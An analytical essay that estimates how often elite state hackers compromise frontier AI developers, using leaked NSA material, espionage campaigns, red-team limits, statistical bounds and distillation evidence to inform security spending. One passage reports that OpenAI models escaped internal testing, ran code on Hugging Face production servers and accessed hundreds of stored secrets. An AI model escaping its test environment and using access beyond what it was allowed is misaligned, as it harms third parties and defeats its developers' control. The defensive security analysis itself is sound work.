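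The total of 231 operations could supply the missing denominator for the detection probability, d, of one of the most capable states in the world. The numerator, the number of these operations that the public knew about, is unknown because the total was published without a list of operations to match against public incidents. If outsiders had known of one, d would be 0.4%, and if they had known of ten, it would be 4%. Very little of the 2011 activity can have been public at the time. Stuxnet, the best-known American operation of the period, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, had come to light in 2010, and Kaspersky did not expose the Equation group until 2015.

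It is also unclear what counts as one operation. The same budget covered a $652 million project called GENIE, which placed hidden software on tens of thousands of machines a year. SecurityWeek reported that the project was due to control at least 85,000 of these implants by the end of the year. Counting operations and counting infected machines could therefore give detection rates that differ by a factor of hundreds. Most of the 231 operations were against Iran, Russia, China and North Korea, which may have found some of them without disclosing it, so a lack of public reports may not mean that the operations went undetected.

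The total of 231 operations is in line with RAND's estimate of how many OC4 operations a top cyber nation can run in a year, so nearly all of them were probably below OC5.

A second leak shows some of what the NSA knew about other countries' hackers. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA hacking tools, including scripts written by an NSA team called Territorial Dispute. NSA operators ran these scripts on machines they had broken into, to check whether another country's hackers were already there. Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest and the security firm Ukatemi spent a year trying to match the scripts' signatures to publicly known hacking groups. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) describes what they found.

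In 2013 the NSA was tracking at least 45 state hacking operations. Even with five more years of public research, the Hungarian team could firmly identify only a handful of them, though it had plausible guesses about many others. If a handful means five, that is 11%. The publicly known share must have been higher, because the team could fail to recognise a group that had already been reported. The NSA typically used only two to five signatures for each group, while security researchers collect dozens or even hundreds, and a file name or two may not be enough to identify one.

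The dates are more informative than the count. Outsiders already knew about Stuxnet and Flame, a large spying toolkit that Kaspersky had found in 2012. But the NSA seems to have been tracking some tools of Dark Hotel, a group possibly from South Korea, in 2011, about three years before anyone publicly described the group. Dark Hotel had been active since 2007, so the NSA took up to four years to find it and the public took seven.

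The NSA had detected all 45 operations, so comparing its list with public knowledge mainly measures what happens *after* a first detection. The comparison confirms what RAND's interviewees said about attacks that never become public, but it can't show how many operations the NSA had missed. The list began with Chinese and Russian groups and grew whenever somebody came across something new. Applying capture-recapture to it and the public record would underestimate the total, because some groups are hard for everyone to find.

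The fast16 entry on the NSA's list took far longer to explain than Dark Hotel. The scripts pair it with the advice to operators "Nothing to see here – carry on". Nobody outside the agency explained the reference until 2026, when researchers at the security company SentinelOne traced it to a sabotage program from 2005. SentinelOne's *fast16* describes how the program altered the results of high-precision engineering and scientific calculations, and how it spread so that every computer in a facility would produce the same wrong answer. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, notes evidence that the United States may have built it.

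That is a delay of about 21 years, and the name was public for the last nine. The curve that Sangari and Dallal fitted to reporting delays penalises anything over ten years. One case is weak evidence of how common such delays are, and the leak had given researchers a clue that most operations never leave. But it does show that at least one of the most skilled operations stayed hidden for longer than most incident databases have existed, and it would have counted as zero in every estimate made before 2026.

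In 2014 Kaspersky found a computer at a research institute in the Middle East, which it called the "Magnet of Threats", that carried tools from the Equation group and at least five other groups. Researchers associate those groups with Britain, Israel, France, a Spanish-speaking country and Russian speakers. An intelligence official told The Intercept that finding several such groups on one machine is a sign that the machine is valuable. Top-tier intrusions are evidently not spread evenly over firms, so an average rate for technology companies could be far too low for the few that every major intelligence service wants to get into.

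### Simulated attacks

A company can avoid the problem of unknown denominators by hiring a group, called a red team, to attack it. The red team knows exactly what it did, so the company can count how much of it the defenders noticed. Red teaming is the only one of the four sources in which the number of undetected intrusions is certain.

Product evaluations work in a similar way. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. In its evaluations, testers imitate a known hacking group step by step and record which steps each security product detects. These results cover individual steps, but estimating d requires detection rates for whole intrusions. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for estimating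 detection of whole intrusions from the step results.

One study applied the results of MITRE's imitation of APT3, an espionage group, to an invented attack that starts with phishing emails to office staff and ends in the control system of a power grid. Each step takes the attacker a random amount of time. If the defender detects a step, the attacker falls back to an earlier one or has to start again. The model calculates how long an attack needs to succeed and the fraction of time the attacker is in position to strike at any moment. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the fraction of time someone is able to copy the weights. A defender can use the model to find the step at which better detection would reduce that fraction most.

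The chance of detecting an attack depends heavily on whether its steps are detected independently. If an attack has ten steps and a product has a 20% chance of detecting each, independently of the others, the chance that it detects at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if the product either recognises a team's way of working or doesn't, so that it detects every step in a fifth of attacks and none in the rest, the chance is only 20%. The second case is more realistic for skilled attackers, because they test their tools against the products they expect to face. The same detection rate per step can therefore correspond to a much lower chance of detecting a state service than a hobbyist.

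A product may also record an attacker's step without anyone noticing the intruder, because nobody reads the record. After the Exchange Online intrusion, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated the attack on a test system. It couldn't forge the access tokens without the stolen key, but it reproduced the way the attackers had copied out the email. CISA concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log. In a product test, the log would have scored 100%. In the real campaign, as far as the Cyber Safety Review Board could tell, one organisation in 22 had the log, read it and acted on it.

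A deeper limitation of product tests is that testers can imitate only techniques that someone has already caught an attacker using. The tests therefore have the same selection bias as the incident record, which limits what they can show about top-tier attackers. If a product detects everything APT3 was known to do, that shows it can find intruders like those already caught, but not that it can find others. CISA's experiment has the same limitation, since it was possible only because the State Department had already discovered the attack.

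Red teams can invent their own methods, but they differ from an OC5 operation in nearly every respect that affects detection. A red team is usually a few people with a contract for some weeks or months, and the short deadline forces them to work quickly, which makes them easier to detect. They can't lawfully bribe or threaten the client's employees, intercept its deliveries or break into its suppliers, all of which would let an intelligence service get in without touching the systems the client is watching. They also often want the defenders to react at some point, because the client is paying to find out whether they do.

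All of this makes a red team easier to catch than an OC5 team, so the detection rate for red teams should be an upper bound on the chance of detecting an OC5 team. But some exercises start with a working account supplied by the client, which skips the entry stage where a real intruder might have set off an alarm. Staff who suspect an exercise may also ignore an alert they would otherwise have pursued. An analyst should check for both problems before treating the rate as a bound.

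Even a red team that imitated an OC5 team perfectly would need many exercises to measure how low the chance of detection is, though fewer would show that it is not high. If the team goes unnoticed in all five of five exercises, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of detection is still 45%. To show that the chance is below 5%, the team would have to go unnoticed 59 times in a row, and no developer will pay for 59 exercises. Developers could pool their results, but the figure would then again be an average over companies with very different defences.

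### The values compared

| Source | What the value describes | Value | Likely error if used for a single-target OC5 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Andersen clients | Chance that a large company's fraud comes to light | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.45) | Far too high; concerns fraud |
| SolarWinds | Chance that an exploited organisation notices within about ten months | About 0.03 | Probably too high, though a watchful victim would do better |
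| Exchange Online | Chance that a victim organisation notices within weeks | About 0.05 | Probably too high; the lowest value such a campaign can give |
| Territorial Dispute | Share of state operations known to the NSA that outsiders could firmly identify | Roughly 0.1 | Unclear; measures disclosure more than detection |
| US intelligence budget | Share of 231 operations publicly known in 2011 | Not calculable | – |
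| Simulated attacks | Chance that defenders notice a known technique or a hired team | Varies with the test | Too high |

The two espionage campaigns are the most relevant, and they suggest that a typical victim of a capable state service has a few per cent chance of noticing the intrusion on its own in the first months. The d₅ of 0.05 used in the invented examples therefore seems less extreme than it may have at first, and for an outside analyst it could even be too high. In the earlier illustration, a detected OC5 intrusion had a 0.16 chance of getting through the remaining three steps to reach a dataset. If the chance of detection is 0.03, d₅ is about 0.005, or one intrusion in 200.

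But both campaigns had dozens of victims, and no source in the table covers an operation in which a top service devoted all its effort to one target. SolarWinds and Exchange Online may not have been OC5 operations. A capable state agency ran each one, but outsiders don't know how high a priority the campaign was or how many people worked on it. If both campaigns were OC4, the step from OC4 to OC5 is still unmeasured, and an analyst has to assume a link between them, as in the estimates that ranged from 5 hidden intrusions to an unlimited number.

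Of these cases, the theft of Microsoft's signing key most resembles a theft of model weights, because the key was also a digital secret that thieves could copy while the original stayed in place. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, but nine months after the discovery it still didn't know how or when the theft had happened. It knows of one earlier intrusion by the same group, Storm-0558, in 2021, but has no direct evidence connecting it to the theft. The theft came to light only because Storm-0558 used the key on other people's mailboxes, one of which belonged to an organisation that was monitoring it. An intelligence service that had stolen a model could run it on its own computers and would never have to touch a system that anyone else was monitoring.

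## Bounds on the top-tier rate for AI developers

An analyst who can't defend any single value of d₅ can still work out which values of r₅ the evidence allows. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. The analyst combines the data with only those assumptions that seem credible, then reports the whole range of answers that remains, the ends of which are called bounds. Researchers often prefer a single number because readers reward one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls the temptation to assume too much to get one "the lure of incredible certitude". Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* states as a law that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

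### A lower bound from one known case

The invented record of 200 firm-years contains one known top-tier intrusion, or 0.005 per firm-year. The full rate is therefore r₅ = 0.005 / d₅, where d₅ is the probability that a top-tier intrusion becomes known. Since d₅ can't exceed 1, the rate is at least 0.005. Raising that minimum requires an assumption about d₅. In the example, 40% of intrusions by ordinary state teams become known. If top-tier intrusions are no more likely to become known than these, d₅ is at most 0.4 and the rate is at least 0.0125, or one intrusion per firm every 80 years. This is easier to believe than the assumption that both kinds are equally likely to become known, which would make the rate exactly 0.0125 but which few people in security would accept.

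*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) recommends this kind of substitution. Economists who study the value of schooling often assume that two groups of people would earn the same on average if they had the same education. Manski and Pepper assume only that one group would earn at least as much as the other. This weaker assumption gives a range rather than a single number, but fewer people will dispute it. The version for intrusions could still be wrong, for instance if intelligence agencies hunt top-tier teams so hard that they catch a larger share of them than of less skilled teams.

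This evidence sets no upper bound on the rate, because the one known case shows only that d₅ is above zero. If d₅ is 0.001, the case implies 5 intrusions per firm-year, and if d₅ is 0.0001, it implies 50. An upper bound requires assuming a minimum value for d₅. If d₅ is between 0.01 and 0.25, the rate is between 0.02 and 0.5 intrusions per firm-year.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range:

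| Assumption about d₅ | Top-tier intrusions per firm-year |
|---|---|
| None | At least 0.005 |
| No higher than for ordinary state teams (0.4) | At least 0.0125 |
| No higher than 0.25 | At least 0.02 |
| Between 0.01 and 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Exactly 0.1, as the logistic link predicts | 0.05 |

The bottom row looks the most useful but has the least support. A reader who doesn't accept the floor of 0.01 can still learn something from the first three rows.

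These figures ignore sampling error, which is large when there is only one known case. For a Poisson count of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.025 to 5.6. Allowing for this widens the range from 0.02 to 0.5 to 0.0005 to 2.8. Sampling error is the larger problem here, because it spans a factor of about 220, while ignorance of d₅ spans a factor of 25. With 100 known cases in 20,000 firm-years, sampling error would span a factor of only about 1.5, and the factor of 25 would not change. Identification would then be the larger problem, as Manski thinks it often is.

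Manski and Pepper also warn that estimated bounds tend to be narrower than the true ones. This happens when an analyst has several estimates of a limit and keeps the tightest. For example, if an analyst uses the lowest detection rate from five exposed campaigns as the ceiling for d₅, that rate will often be low by chance.

### The public record on AI developers

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Neither the Meta leak nor the Mistral leak is known to have involved a break-in. The table lists some of the better-documented cases at AI companies, with rough attacker levels.

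| Case | Attacker | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of Meta and Mistral models | Unclear; no sign of a state | Copies appeared outside the companies |
| Chip documents taken from Google | Insider (OC3) | – |
| Theft of Microsoft's signing key, discovered in 2023 | Chinese state-linked group (OC4, possibly OC5) | A customer noticed the key in use |
| Unauthorised use of Anthropic models, 2026 | Contractors at suppliers (OC3 at most) | Outside tip |
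| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own models (no level fits) | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI identified the attacker |
| Entry into OpenAI, September 2026 | Three security researchers (about OC2) | The researchers reported it |

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the Google case, in which an engineer left with more than 500 documents about chip design. He took no model weights, but with ordinary insider access he got further than most outside attackers in the table.

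According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few of the contractors who labelled data for Anthropic through its suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but by then the route had been open unnoticed for several weeks. Nobody took weights or got into the core networks, so the case does not count as a successful intrusion as defined here.

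Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had escaped from internal testing. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. If OpenAI had said nothing, an analyst would have had to guess whether a gang or a state was behind the attack, and would probably have assigned it to the wrong tier.

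Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have found the intruder through its own monitoring, and it doesn't train frontier models. The other known discoveries depended on a tip, an alert customer, a public copy or intruders who admitted what they had done. The table may understate developers' ability to detect intruders, because a company that catches one has little reason to tell anyone.

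The record contains no confirmed OC5 intrusion at a frontier developer, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is loose. Suppose five companies have each trained frontier models for four years, for a total of 20 firm-years. By the zero-count rule, the 95% upper bound is 0.15 intrusions per firm-year if detection is certain and 3 if d₅ is 0.05. At the lower detection probability, even if each developer suffered a top-tier intrusion every two years on average, there would be a 61% chance that none of them became known.

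An analyst can also take a lower bound from a larger group of firms, by assuming that top-tier states break into frontier AI developers at least as often as into technology companies generally. This is another inequality of the kind Manski and Pepper use. If the 200 firm-years in the example came from technology companies, the lower bound of 0.0125 would apply to AI developers too. The assumption seems reasonable because frontier weights are far more valuable to a state than what most technology companies hold. It could fail if developers were much better defended against the top tier than other firms, but the recent security reviews suggest they are not.

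### How many operations can a state run?

States have a limited number of skilled people, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) reserves OC5 for a handful of operations. If an analyst could cap the number of these operations, the cap would give an upper bound on r₅ that doesn't depend on d₅, no matter how few intrusions anybody noticed.

Suppose that three states can each run five OC5 operations at a time and that each operation takes three years, so that together they complete five a year. If there are five AI developers and every operation succeeds against one of them, the rate is 1 intrusion per firm-year. If at most a fifth of the operations target AI developers, the rate is at most 0.2. An upper bound on the rate also gives a lower bound on d₅. If known intrusions occur at a rate of 0.005 per firm-year and the true rate is at most 0.2, d₅ must be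 at least 0.025.

The arithmetic is sound, but each input is a guess. Nobody outside government knows how many operations count as top-priority. The closest available figure comes from a leaked American budget, which counted 231 offensive operations of all kinds in 2011. If a single country aimed that many at five developers, the cap would be about 46 per developer per year, which rules out almost no plausible rate.

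The share of top-priority operations aimed at AI developers is probably rising. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of AI research, rival states will have strong reasons to sabotage each other's models as well as steal them. If those models are among the most valuable things on earth, as Thiergart expects, an estimate of one-fifth for that share seems too low.

One operation can also produce several intrusions. The SolarWinds attackers got into about a hundred organisations through one supplier, and AI developers share cloud providers, chip makers and contractors. If each operation targeted a shared supplier and gave access to all five developers, a cap of five operations a year would allow up to 25 intrusions a year, or 5 per firm-year.

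AI weakens any cap based on manpower. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that attackers can now work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Because RAND's scale measures capability, a team of 200 with AI agents counts as OC5 if it can do the work of 1,000 experts. A state with the same staff could then run five times as many such operations. The report's cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits, and CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. That summary probably goes too far for the top tier, since Anthropic can report only the misuse it caught, and an OC5 team might avoid an American company's model. But an analyst who set a manpower cap in 2024 should raise it.

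### The December 2026 security reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair because an outsider can miss defences, but the same lack of access can also hide vulnerabilities.

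Anthropic's August risk report put state attackers who use new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Similarly, Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind.

Strong defences could put an upper bound on the rate. If states made at most one OC5 attempt per developer per year, and a developer could show that such attempts succeed at most 5% of the time, the rate would be at most 0.05 a year. An SL5 facility might one day support that claim, but a company at SL3 can't make it. An OC5 attempt against such a company might succeed nearly every time, which leaves the bound at 1. The reviews therefore remove one possible reason for thinking the rate is low.

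Weak defences don't show that the top-tier intrusion rate is high, because a company with weak defences may not have been attacked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the security level applies to the labs and not to their models. A developer could guard the weights of its best model more closely than its overall level suggests, and an attack on those weights would then be less likely to succeed.

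### Signs that a stolen model is in use

Using a stolen model may reveal the theft, as using Microsoft's stolen key did. Signs might include a foreign model that closely resembles an American one, or a foreign company that catches up unusually fast and cheaply.

The absence of such signs is weak evidence against theft, because a state could keep the model for its own analysts and hackers. Watching for them is another detection method with its own unknown probability of success. If each theft has a 2% chance of producing a sign, 20 firm-years without one give a 95% upper limit of 7.5 thefts per firm-year.

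The presence of such signs is now also hard to interpret, because a company can imitate a model by training on its outputs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes this happening on a very large scale. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies hid behind resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

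A model trained this way picks up some of the original's abilities and habits without anyone having accessed the original's weights. The agencies also say that distillation shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs, so it explains fast, cheap progress too.

A suspiciously similar foreign model is weaker evidence of theft if distillation often produces such models anyway. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a theft at 10%, and a stolen model would lead to a similar foreign one 90% of the time. If similar models appeared only 5% of the time without a theft, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one would raise the chance of a theft to 67%. If distillation makes them appear 80% of the time without a theft, the chance rises only to 11%.

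A close resemblance between models doesn't necessarily indicate wrongdoing. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does to make Gemini Flash, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research.

Some evidence could still separate the two explanations. An imitation has different weights from the original, so a direct comparison would settle the matter if the suspect model's weights were public. But a state that had stolen a model would have good reason not to publish its weights unaltered. The agencies also advise developers to subtly change the answers their models give to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. If those changes showed up in a rival's model, they would point to distillation, but they wouldn't rule out theft by the same people or by others.

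### Reporting the estimate

A single figure for r₅ would hide how much the estimate depends on d₅. Using the same record, an analyst who assumed a d₅ of 0.25 would report one top-tier intrusion per firm every 50 years, while another who assumed 0.01 would report one every two years. Manski calls contradictory predictions of this kind "dueling certitudes". It is better to show the rate for each assumed value of d₅ and mark the value at which a decision would change.

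Consider a developer deciding whether to pay for much stronger protection. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports what that would involve, according to Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. They would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow their research. Suppose that this costs $200 million a year, lost research time included, and prevents 80% of top-tier compromises, and that the average compromise does $5 billion of damage. The spending pays for itself if

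r₅ > 200 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.05.

With known intrusions at 0.005 per firm-year, r₅ exceeds 0.05 when d₅ is below 0.1.

| Assumed d₅ | Rate per firm-year | 95% range from sampling error | Chance of a compromise within three years | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0125 | 0.0003 to 0.07 | 4% | No |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0005 to 0.11 | 6% | No |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.28 | 14% | Break-even |
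| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.003 to 0.56 | 26% | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 to 2.8 | 78% | Yes |

The three-year chances and the last column use the central rates. A board would find it easier to discuss whether more than one in ten top-tier intrusions becomes known than to discuss r₅. In the SolarWinds and Exchange Online campaigns, 3% to 5% of victims noticed the intrusion on their own, which favours paying. The security team might reply that it watches its network far more closely than those victims did. Simulated attacks could test that claim, but they would give only an upper limit for d₅ because it also depends on attribution and disclosure.

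Sometimes the lower bound is enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile. If the average compromise did $25 billion of damage, the break-even rate would be 0.01, which is below the lower bound of 0.0125. The spending would then be worthwhile for any d₅ up to 0.4, regardless of the floor. This again ignores sampling error, which is a serious omission with only one known case. In every row of the table, the 95% range includes the original break-even rate of 0.05.

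Manski argues that people can choose sensibly in this position without first settling on one theory. One method economists use is minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose the developer faces the same range of 0.02 to 0.5 and the same damage of $5 billion. If it doesn't pay and the rate is 0.5, it loses $1.8 billion a year more than necessary. If it pays and the rate is 0.02, it wastes $120 million a year. Minimax regret therefore favours paying.

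However, the answer depends on the floor set for d₅. If that floor were 0.08 instead of 0.01, the highest possible rate would be about 0.06. Not paying would then cost at most $50 million a year more than necessary, and the recommendation would reverse. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the floor, a practice that Manski lists as "conflating science and advocacy". The report to the board should say who chose the floor and on what evidence.

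The missing upper bound matters most if the rate might be very high. The calculation so far counts the damage from each compromise separately, but an attacker who already has the weights gains little from stealing them again. At a rate of 0.5, preventing 80% of compromises raises the chance of getting through three years without one from 22% to 74%. At a rate of 3, the chance rises from almost nothing to 17%, and at a rate of 10 it barely changes. A developer that believed the rate was 10 would do better to plan for a rival that already has its model.
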